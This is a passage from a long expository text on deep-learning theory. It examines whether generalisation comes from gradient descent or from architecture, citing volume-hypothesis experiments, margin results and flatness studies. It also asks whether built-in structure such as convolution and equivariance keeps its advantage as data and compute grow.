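Deep learning, as researchers now use the term, combines all three. This broad definition covers the transformer and probably most of what will follow it. But it also makes the claim that there has been only one breakthrough almost impossible to refute, since any new method that trains a deep network counts as an application of deep learning. A narrower definition, such as the combination of convolution, ReLUs and dropout that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, makes the claim testable and false, because the transformer does not use convolution.

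### Necessary, sufficient or most important

The claim that deep learning was the breakthrough could mean that progress depended on it, that it was enough by itself to produce the progress, or that it contributed more than anything else, and each of these needs different evidence.

The 2012 results suggest that deep learning was necessary for accurate image recognition at the time, since no other entry came close. They can't show whether other methods would have matched it with as much effort and computing power.

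Deep learning was not sufficient by itself, because researchers had the idea for decades before it worked on large photographs. Sutskever's version of the claim, that deep learning is sufficient given enough data and computation, is more plausible. Even then, deep learning needs a network whose biases suit the problem and initial weights that let training start.

Whether deep learning contributed most is harder to decide, and more historical evidence would not be enough. Suppose that performance *P* is the product of the quality of the idea, *I*, and the amount of computation, *C*:

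$$P=I\times C$$

If either is zero, performance is zero. By this test the idea deserves all the credit, and so does computation. To get shares that add up to 100%, one has to choose a baseline and measure the improvement from there. Say that *I* rises from 1 to 3 and *C* from 1 to 10, so that performance rises from 1 to 30, a gain of 29. The idea's share then depends on which change one counts first:

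| Order | Gain from the idea | Gain from computation | Idea's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea first | 2 | 27 | 7% |
| Computation first | 20 | 9 | 69% |

The idea contributes more in the second row because it multiplies a larger amount of computation. If we compare ratios instead of differences, the order doesn't matter. The idea multiplied performance by 3 and computation multiplied it by 10, for a total factor of 30. Since log 30 = log 3 + log 10, the idea's share is log 3 / log 30, or 32%.

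This share still depends on the baseline. If the same idea is 100 times better than an older and weaker method, its share measured from that method is 67%. If the baseline is no learning method at all, no ratio exists. Gains in real performance also don't simply multiply. An idea that improves a scaling exponent helps more at larger scales, so its share grows with computation. Researchers who measure shares of progress therefore have to fix a starting system and a period first.

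Much of the disagreement between Lee and Karpathy comes from their different baselines. Lee compares AI before and after deep learning, which makes the idea look responsible for nearly all the progress. Karpathy compares deep learning in 2012 with LeCun's 1989 network, which already used deep learning, so the idea cannot explain any of the difference.

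## Whether the useful bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture

Sutskever's argument left open why training finds weight settings that work on new photographs. Gradient descent may favour these settings (an optimiser bias), or the architecture may make them so common that almost any search for weights that fit the training data ends at one. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by keeping the network the same and replacing gradient descent with random guessing.

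### Gradient descent and the widest margin

The clearest example of an optimiser bias comes from a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. It computes a weighted sum *w*·*x* of the input and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. When the input is a pair of numbers, the boundary between yes and no is a straight line. If one line separates the two classes of training examples, many slightly different lines usually do too. The margin of a line is its distance from the nearest training example.

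Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the line with the widest margin, although the training objective doesn't mention margins. The usual objective adds up the following loss over all examples, where the label *y* is 1 for yes and −1 for no:

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-y\,(w\cdot x)}\right)$$

Once the classifier gets every example right, scaling up all the weights by the same factor lowers the loss without moving the line between the classes. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues, and the line's position depends only on their proportions.

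When the loss on an example is small, the example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e<sup>−*y*(*w*·*x*)</sup>. Suppose that *y*(*w*·*x*) is 1 for one example and 2 for another that lies farther from the line. After the weights have grown tenfold, these values are 10 and 20, and the nearer example has about 22,000 times as much influence. Eventually only the nearest examples matter, and the line settles where its margin is widest. After *t* steps the weights are

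$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where *ŵ* is the widest-margin solution. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term comes to dominate.

This happens very slowly. The distance from the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls about a thousandfold over the same steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why training can still improve a classifier long after its training error has reached zero.

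*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) links this result to generalisation through standard bounds, which imply that classifiers with large margins do well on new examples. Intuitively, when the margin is large, a new example close to a training example will fall on the same side of the line.

The preference comes from the optimiser, because other optimisers have different preferences. Changing one weight at a time leads to a different kind of margin, and Adam also alters the bias. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and a restricted case of deep networks in which training adjusts a single layer. It also doesn't explain why deep networks do better than older methods such as support vector machines, which maximise the margin explicitly.

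### Random guessing as a substitute for training

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) argued that gradient descent is not the main reason networks generalise. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise badly. One reason to expect this is that random networks tend to compute simple functions.

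The volume of a group of weight settings here means the probability that a random draw of weights belongs to it. The experimenter chooses the distribution for the draw, such as every weight being equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by guess-and-check. Their program drew all the weights at random, checked whether the network labelled every training example correctly, and started again if it didn't. They then measured the accuracy of the successful networks on test data. No gradient guided the search, so if these networks did well on average, most of the weight settings that fit the training data must generalise.

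The number of tries this test needs grows exponentially with the number of training examples. A function that labels inputs by coin toss fits 16 yes/no examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about four billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tries. Networks can need fewer tries if the correct labelling is simple, but guess-and-check is still practical only for very small training sets. Chiang and colleagues found that, on such sets, guess-and-check was about as accurate on test data as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common version of gradient descent that computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

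### An objection about the initial weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that this comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets every example right. The steps then become tiny too, and training almost stops while the margin is still narrow.

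Peleg and Hein repeated the test with LeNet, LeCun's convolutional design from the 1990s. They took 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used each method to obtain 2,000 networks that fit the images.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, large initial weights | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

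Smaller weights don't help guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number multiplies both of the network's outputs by that number, so the larger output stays larger.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already had no training errors, yet more training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So in this setting the best solutions are rare among those that fit the training data, but gradient descent still finds them. The architecture also contributes a lot. Guessing between two digits gives about 50% accuracy, and random sampling beats that by about 33 points without gradient descent, compared with 46 points for SGD.

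SGD improved as the layers became wider, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either left SGD unchanged or made it worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They limit the finding about depth to very small training sets, because deeper networks often generalise well with enough data.

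Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves with width. They compared networks of different widths at the same loss, after dividing each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how sharply the output can change when the input changes, the trend reversed. They based their own conclusion on average accuracy, which does not require rescaling the outputs.

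All these tests used two classes and at most 32 training images.

### A physical method with the opposite result

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found support for the volume hypothesis using methods from physics. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy of a molecule. The entropy of a group of weight settings is the logarithm of its volume. For each level of training loss, they looked for the test performance with the highest entropy, which is what a typical random network with that loss would achieve. They compared this with the average test performance of networks trained by SGD to the same loss.

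The typical networks did better than networks trained with SGD at classifying points on two spirals, predicting house prices and recognising handwritten digits. They did slightly better or about as well at predicting a property of polymers from their chemical formulas. The advantage was also strong for a ten-layer convolutional network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Earlier, Ge Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that, on a spiral task, weights that overfit badly exist but occupy too little volume to be a likely result of training.

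The advantage over gradient-based training shrank as the networks became wider. On another spiral task, the advantage was clear in a network with 30 units per layer and gone in one with 1,000. This trend agrees with Peleg and Hein's results for SGD.

The same group found that gradient descent can do considerably worse than typical sampling in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it turns to glass instead of forming crystals. In this analogy, gradient descent reaches low loss too quickly and gets stuck at weights that don't generalise.

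### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the two sets of results differ because of the amount of training data. To test this, they needed to know what guess-and-check would find on training sets too large to run it on.

They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so the number of weight settings is finite. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore more than 10<sup>22,865</sup> settings. The aim is to estimate *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, does this by a random walk:

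1. Set the estimate of *g* to 1 for every pair of accuracies, set a count of visits to zero, and choose a factor *f* of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here between three and nine, and measure the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or always if this ratio is above 1. The new accuracies are *A*′ and *Q*′.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by *f* and add one to its count of visits.
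5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace *f* with its square root, and continue.
6. Stop when *f* is very close to 1.

The acceptance rule makes the walk favour pairs of accuracies with low estimates. If one pair has 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk will at first visit it much more often. Each visit to a pair raises that pair's estimate and makes another visit less likely. The visits even out only when the estimate for the more common pair is about 1,000 times the other's, which is the correct ratio. Large values of *f* give a rough estimate quickly, and smaller ones refine it.

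Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, with occasional exchanges between walks. The longest run took 645 hours. They then looked for the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit every training example. The number of settings falls so steeply above and below this accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly find one with a test accuracy close to it.

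The base network has one convolutional layer and two dense layers. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider version has twice as many units in its hidden dense layer. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with binary weights by a version of gradient descent that used the whole training set at every step. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

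| Data and network | 30 images: random | 30 images: trained | 300 images: random | 300 images: trained | 600 images: random | 600 images: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
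| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

The advantage of gradient descent was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all six rows. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. It didn't shrink at every step. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6, although the trained accuracies there varied by several points between runs. Training on small batches usually gave lower accuracy and a smaller advantage, such as 6.7 points for the base network on MNIST with 600 images.

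The peak also became sharper as the training set grew. With little data, the networks that fit it differ a lot in how well they generalise, so the optimiser can affect the result more. More examples rule out many of these networks, and the rest generalise more similarly.

### How far the gap shrinks

Whether gradient descent becomes less important with more data also depends on how one measures its advantage. Both methods approach 100% accuracy as data grows, so the difference in percentage points must eventually shrink, but the ratio of their error rates need not. On MNIST, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under gradient descent with 30 images (71.5% against 41.3%), and 2.2 times with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%), so the advantage of gradient descent grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by both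 measures.

Dataset size alone cannot explain why the earlier experiments disagree either. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large samples, but typical networks beat SGD on the digit-recognition test, which had only 250 training images, and on a spiral test with 40 points. In Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, random sampling was still far behind SGD with 300 images.

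The number of weights per training example is another possible explanation. In the table below, the networks with binary weights are from Pakman and colleagues and the others are from Yang and colleagues.

| Task | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 362 | 250 | 1.4 | Random |
| Two spirals | 116 | 40 | 2.9 | Random |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | 9 | Random |
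| CIFAR-10 | 43,604 | 2,500 | 17 | Random |
| Polymers | 38,501 | 449 | 86 | Random, slightly, or equal |
| MNIST, base | 75,958 (binary) | 600 | 127 | Trained, by 13.5 points |
| MNIST, base | 75,958 (binary) | 300 | 253 | Trained, by 16.6 points |
| MNIST, base | 75,958 (binary) | 30 | 2,532 | Trained, by 30.2 points |
| Spiral regression | over 1,000,000 | 250 | over 4,000 | About equal |

Random sampling does better where there are few weights per example, and trained networks mostly do better where there are many. But the last row doesn't fit this pattern, and Pakman and colleagues' wider networks did not have consistently larger gaps than the base network. The two groups also used different kinds of weights and training methods, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. An experiment that varied width and dataset size together, with real-valued weights, would be more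 informative.

Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks differ from ordinary ones and that they did not try to model large-scale training. About 99% of the base network's weights are in one dense layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about architectures with more built-in structure. The 600 images are also only 1% of the full MNIST training set.

### Why one small solution implies many large ones

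Theory can address larger datasets. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) studied a learning rule that picks a network uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. They proved that this rule generalises if a much smaller network can also explain the data.

The large network has *W* units in each of *D* layers, with weights limited to a fixed range. Suppose that a network with *w* units in each of *d* layers closely approximates the true function. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the randomly chosen network is wrong by more than a set tolerance is then at most about

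$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The small network fits inside the large one if it uses *w* of the *W* units in each layer and any spare layers pass the result along. The other units must not affect these *w* units, so all the weights into the *w* units must be close to particular values, many of them zero. That restricts about *wW* weights in each layer, or *wWD* across all *D* layers. The remaining weights can take almost any value because they don't affect the output. If each restricted weight must lie within a fraction 1/*q* of its range, the share of all weight settings that reproduce the small network is at least about *q*<sup>−*wWD*</sup>.

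A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs has a chance of about e<sup>−ε*n*</sup> of fitting *n* examples. The bad networks that survive the training data therefore have at most about that much volume. The good ones outweigh them when

$$\varepsilon n> wWD\ln q.$$

The remaining factor *d* comes from ln *q*. Small errors in an early layer can grow in each later layer, so the precision that a small network's weights need may increase exponentially with depth.

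If the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units and the small one has three layers of ten, *wdWD* is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. With ten million examples, the bound on the error would be about 3%, before constants and logarithms. The bound depends on the smallest network that works, and nobody has to know or find that network. The argument is a version of the countable-hypothesis bound, in which a function's prior probability is the fraction of weight settings that produce it.

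Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result for weights that can take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and to data with some wrong labels. The random network has to reproduce the wrong labels, but it can still be right almost everywhere else. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, each changing its output only near one mislabelled example. But if a share *s* of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is about *Ws*, where *W* is the number of units per layer. With 1,000 units per layer, the bound guarantees nothing once one label in 1,000 is wrong.

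The theorem shows that a network can in principle generalise without a useful bias from the optimiser, if the problem has a simple enough solution and there is enough data. It gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that random sampling is as good as gradient descent. It also gives no useful limit for Peleg and Hein's or Pakman and colleagues' experiments, because their training sets are too small.

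### A case where gradient descent is necessary

The bound gets worse as the large network gets wider, even if the problem stays the same. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simplified model that very wide networks can indeed lose all benefit from random sampling.

The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table has low rank, meaning it has a simple structure. In a rank-one table of film ratings, for example, every rating is one number for the viewer multiplied by one number for the film. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, which correspond to the layers of a network and can have a nonlinear step between them. In the experiments, the table had 25 entries and the learner received only 15 measurements, so many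 different tables fit the measurements.

Alexander and colleagues proved that as width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Their proof covers activation functions such as tanh, where reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the table become independent of each other, so matching the measurements gives no information about the rest of the table. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small initial weights does recover the table, at least with two layers and no nonlinear step, so gradient descent is necessary in this case.

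Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to a rank-one table, so a deep network with random weights rarely produces anything else. If the true table has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check succeeds approaches 1 as layers are added. In the experiments, gradient descent did well with nearly every width and depth, while guess-and-check improved with depth and got worse with width.

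These results may not carry over to photographs, because the table's columns correspond to the network's outputs for inputs that have nothing in common, much as in Li and colleagues' toy task. Two photographs of cats do have things in common, and a very wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Yang and colleagues' widest network no longer outperformed gradient-based training, but it still did better than chance. The benefit of depth also depends on the network's preference matching the problem, since the theorem covers only true tables of rank one.

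Alexander and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The constants in their theorems are unknown, so the effects are certain only when the width or depth is large enough. The theorem about width also fixes in advance how closely a network must fit the measurements, and it leaves open whether guess-and-check would work under a stricter requirement.

### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if considerable changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better. One reason is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so their description is shorter. Another is that if small changes to the weights don't change how the network classifies any training example, the examples probably lie well away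 from the boundary between classes.

Flatness and volume are closely related because networks have so many weights. In a network with 75,958 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10<sup>328</sup> times the volume. A method that landed at random would therefore almost always end up in a flat region. Gradient descent may also favour flat regions. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* reports that instabilities during training favour flatter solutions. A flat solution is therefore not evidence that the useful bias comes from gradient descent or that it comes from the architecture.

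Flatness is also hard to define. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten does not change the function, but can make the minimum look much sharper. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, still consider the link between flatness and generalisation fairly robust.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found an important exception. They asked why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that come from training on a large one, even though those networks also fit the small dataset. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and other datasets, then estimated the volume each solution occupies when the loss is computed on the small dataset alone. They did this by moving away from the solution in 500 random directions and measuring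 how far they could go before the loss passed a threshold.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data generalised much better but occupied much less volume, so the best solutions for the small dataset were sharp and hard to find. Adding examples shrank the volume of almost all solutions, but the large, mediocre ones shrank faster, until the good ones were large relative to them.

Fan and colleagues also produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. These solutions still fitted the original examples, but they generalised badly and typically had less volume than the normal solutions. So volume can explain why training avoids very bad solutions, but this doesn't imply that training finds the best ones. This agrees with Pakman and colleagues' results for 30 images, where the most common kind of network that fitted the data performed well above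 chance but well below networks trained by gradient descent.

The measurements have weaknesses. They cover only the part of a region that straight lines from the solution can reach, and the largest distance found dominates the estimate. They also measure one region at a time, whereas the volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all solutions that generalise equally well. Many small regions could together have more volume than one large region. Fan and colleagues suggest this could explain the results on modular arithmetic tasks and a spiral problem, where training found solutions with less volume than those found by training on larger datasets.

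### Which networks and datasets the evidence covers

For networks with up to about 150,000 weights and training sets of up to a few thousand examples, the architecture supplies a substantial part of the useful bias. Random networks that fit the data do much better than chance in every image experiment. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling of the base network achieved 38% of the trained network's gain over guessing, and with 600 images it achieved 83%. Gradient descent adds most when there are few examples for the size of the network. In very small networks it may add nothing or do harm.

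Nobody has run these tests at the scale of the networks that made deep learning successful. AlexNet had about 50 weights per training image, which is within the range of the small experiments, but nothing shows that this ratio is what matters. Large language models don't fit their training text exactly, so a test that starts from perfect fits doesn't apply to them in its present form.

The credit may also be impossible to divide cleanly between the optimiser and the architecture. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but left guess-and-check about as accurate as before, so the improvement needed both the wider architecture and gradient descent.

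## Whether built-in structure still matters as data and compute grow

The theorems on convolution show that the right structure can save a great many examples, but they concern artificial tasks. Whether the saving lasts in large networks depends on which part of a scaling law the structure changes. Suppose that one method's error falls as 1/*C*<sup>0.10</sup>, where *C* is the growth in compute since the start. Another method starts with twice the error but has an exponent of 0.15. They are level when

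$$\frac{2}{C^{0.15}}=\frac{1}{C^{0.10}},\quad\text{so}\quad C^{0.05}=2\quad\text{and}\quad C=2^{20}.$$

The second method catches up only after compute has grown about a million times, and after another factor of a million it has half the error of the first. If an experiment covered only a thousandfold range, the second method's error would still be 42% higher at the end, so the experimenters would have to compare slopes to see which method eventually wins.

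### Plain networks on photographs

In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues tested the extreme case by training dense networks, which have no locality or weight sharing, to recognise photographs, using a single graphics processor. For comparison, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network. They first trained some of the dense networks on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12 million images in 11,000 classes, and then adapted them to a smaller dataset. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent.

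| Network | Pre-training | Data augmentation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6 blocks | none | no | 58.1 | 8.7 |
| Dense, 6 blocks | none | yes | 75.4 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-18 | none | yes | 93.2 | 69.7 |
| Dense, 6 blocks | ImageNet-21k | no | 69.9 | 15.2 |
| Dense, 6 blocks | ImageNet-21k | yes | 91.5 | 38.7 |
| Dense, 12 blocks | ImageNet-21k | yes | 94.2 | 43.3 |
| Dense, 12 blocks, averaged over 100 crops | ImageNet-21k | yes | 95.5 | 51.5 |

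A pre-trained dense network did better on CIFAR-10 than a ResNet-18 that was not pre-trained. It also classified just over half of the ImageNet photographs correctly, out of 1,000 possible classes, which had once been argued to be impossible for such a network with any compute then available. But the ResNet-18 was 18 points better on ImageNet, also without pre-training. Part of that gap may come from image size, because the dense networks were given photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and the ResNet was not.

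Much of the improvement came from data augmentation. The training images were randomly flipped and cropped, and MixUp blended pairs of images and their labels. For the pre-trained six-block network, augmentation raised accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The same network reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on 12 million images without augmentation, but 75.4% after training on 50,000 images with it. The higher figure also reflects much longer training (5,000 passes through the data), which augmentation made possible by delaying overfitting.

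Augmentation is an inductive bias, because a network trained on shifted copies of images learns that position doesn't matter, which is roughly what convolution builds in. Bachmann and colleagues call it an indirect inductive bias, and they found that dense networks trained with augmentation learned features that respond to smaller regions of the image. Augmentation moves some of the structure from the network into the data, so these results don't show that data alone can replace built-in structure.

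The dense networks did not fully learn to recognise objects regardless of their position in the image. Averaging predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised accuracy by about eight percentage points on ImageNet, where the main object is often off centre, but by little more than one on CIFAR-10, where it is usually in the middle.

The missing structure also affected how best to use compute. For the dense networks, the best number of training images grew with compute *C* as *C*<sup>0.65</sup>, and the best number of weights as *C*<sup>0.35</sup>. With ten times more compute, a dense network should therefore have about 2.2 times as many weights and train on about 4.5 times as many images, whereas for language models, weights and data should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. This fits Welling's view that a learner with less built-in knowledge needs more data. The study fitted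 no scaling law for convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how the gap between them and dense networks changes with scale.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

A vision transformer has more built-in structure than a dense network and less than a convolutional one. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) compared vision transformers with ResNets, which are convolutional. They pre-trained both on different-sized subsets of JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images, then used ImageNet to test what the networks had learned. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed. With 90 million or more, it did better, and a larger pair showed the same reversal.

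"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". When data was plentiful, its vision transformers reached the same accuracy as ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute. Adding convolutional layers at the front of the transformers helped slightly at small compute budgets and made no difference at large ones.

Training had supplied some of the missing structure. A vision transformer gives each image patch a list of numbers for its position, which initially carries no information about where the patch lies. After training, neighbouring patches had similar lists, and so did patches in the same row or column. Some attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in the early layers drew only on nearby patches, as a convolution does.

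The ResNet was an old design, and later work with newer designs weakened the conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network that matched or outperformed a leading kind of vision transformer of similar size when both were pre-trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet. The best vision transformer of 2020 had reached 88.55%, but it was 2.3 times as large and used 23 times as many pre-training images. Built-in structure evidently still reduced the amount of data needed, even when pre-training used more than ten million images.

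Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained NFNets, a purely convolutional design, on about four billion labelled images and compared the results with published results for vision transformers pre-trained on three billion. They estimated the transformers' compute figures themselves.

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training (processor core hours) |
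|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Smith and colleagues think this reinforces Sutton's bitter lesson, since compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result also counts against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, because convolution didn't hold the network back at four billion images. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had optimised NFNets for the processor on which they measured the hours. All four scores also lie within a quarter of a point, so a single benchmark may hide differences that a harder test would show.

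Both designs also share weights across the image and start from small regions, so the comparison was between more and less built-in structure. In Favero's theoretical study, the scaling exponent depended on locality but not on translation invariance. From that result, we would expect a tie like this one if the transformer learns locality early.

### A physical task with an exact symmetry

Photographs are an imperfect test of built-in symmetry because their own symmetry is only approximate. Shifting a photograph pushes part of it out of the frame, and photographers tend to centre their subjects, so position carries some information. Physical laws, by contrast, have exact symmetries, so rotating a whole experiment, including the direction of gravity, rotates the outcome with it.

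In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) studied scaling with simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They trained networks to predict the objects' next positions from the previous two, and compared a standard transformer with one whose layers are equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Both treated the parts of the scene as an unordered set, so even the standard transformer had one symmetry built in.

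One experiment fixed compute at 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million tokens to 200 billion. The equivariant network performed far better than the standard transformer on small datasets. But when the experimenters applied a new random transformation, such as a rotation, to each scene on every pass, the standard transformer became just as data-efficient, provided it trained for thousands of passes. When it trained on each scene only once, this augmentation made no difference.

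In the other experiment data was practically unlimited and compute ranged from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The lowest error for a budget of *C* operations was

$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

At every compute budget, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard network. Given the standard network's scaling exponent, halving its error would take about 13 times as much compute, so equivariance had a compute-equivalent gain of about 13. Data augmentation had closed the gap in data efficiency, but it did not close this gap in compute.

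The standard transformer's exponent is slightly larger, so if extrapolated, the two curves would cross at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred million times more than the largest run used. This forecast is very unreliable. The 95% intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost entirely, so the curves may never cross.

Counting operations can also be misleading. Brehmer and colleagues report that two networks with the same nominal count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the processors inefficiently. Most of a 13-fold advantage in operations could therefore disappear when measured in hours, until someone writes faster code.

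### Molecular forces, where the exponents differed

Chemists need the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers train networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, to approximate their results. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms, as Battaglia's graph networks do, but differ in the geometric information those messages carry.

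| Network | Geometric information | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

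If these exponents hold at larger scales, a network that has to learn the symmetry falls further behind one with the symmetry built in as compute grows. The 95% intervals for the exponents are narrow, at 0.141 to 0.143 for the unconstrained network and 0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN. eSEN also has a better slope than the unconstrained network when compute is measured in processor hours, so slower code does not account for the result.

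They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through the training objective. For each molecule, the network also had to predict the energy and forces of five randomly rotated copies, and its errors on the copies counted as a penalty. Each training step took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. At equal compute, the network's error was therefore about 29% higher than without the penalty.

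Augmentation had a similar limit. With only 1% of the molecules and 100 passes through them, the unconstrained network overfitted and stopped following its scaling law. Random rotations restored the law with the same exponent, about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing. The two studies agree that augmentation makes up for a shortage of data but doesn't make the network learn faster from plentiful data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one kind of penalty. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) proposes another, which trains a transformer so that a second network can predict how rotating a molecule changes the transformer's internal representation.

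Symmetry alone doesn't explain why some models had better exponents than others. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged, yet it had a better exponent than EGNN, which carries vectors. eSEN's exponent also improved when the researchers raised the order of its geometric quantities from two to four, although every version was equally symmetric.

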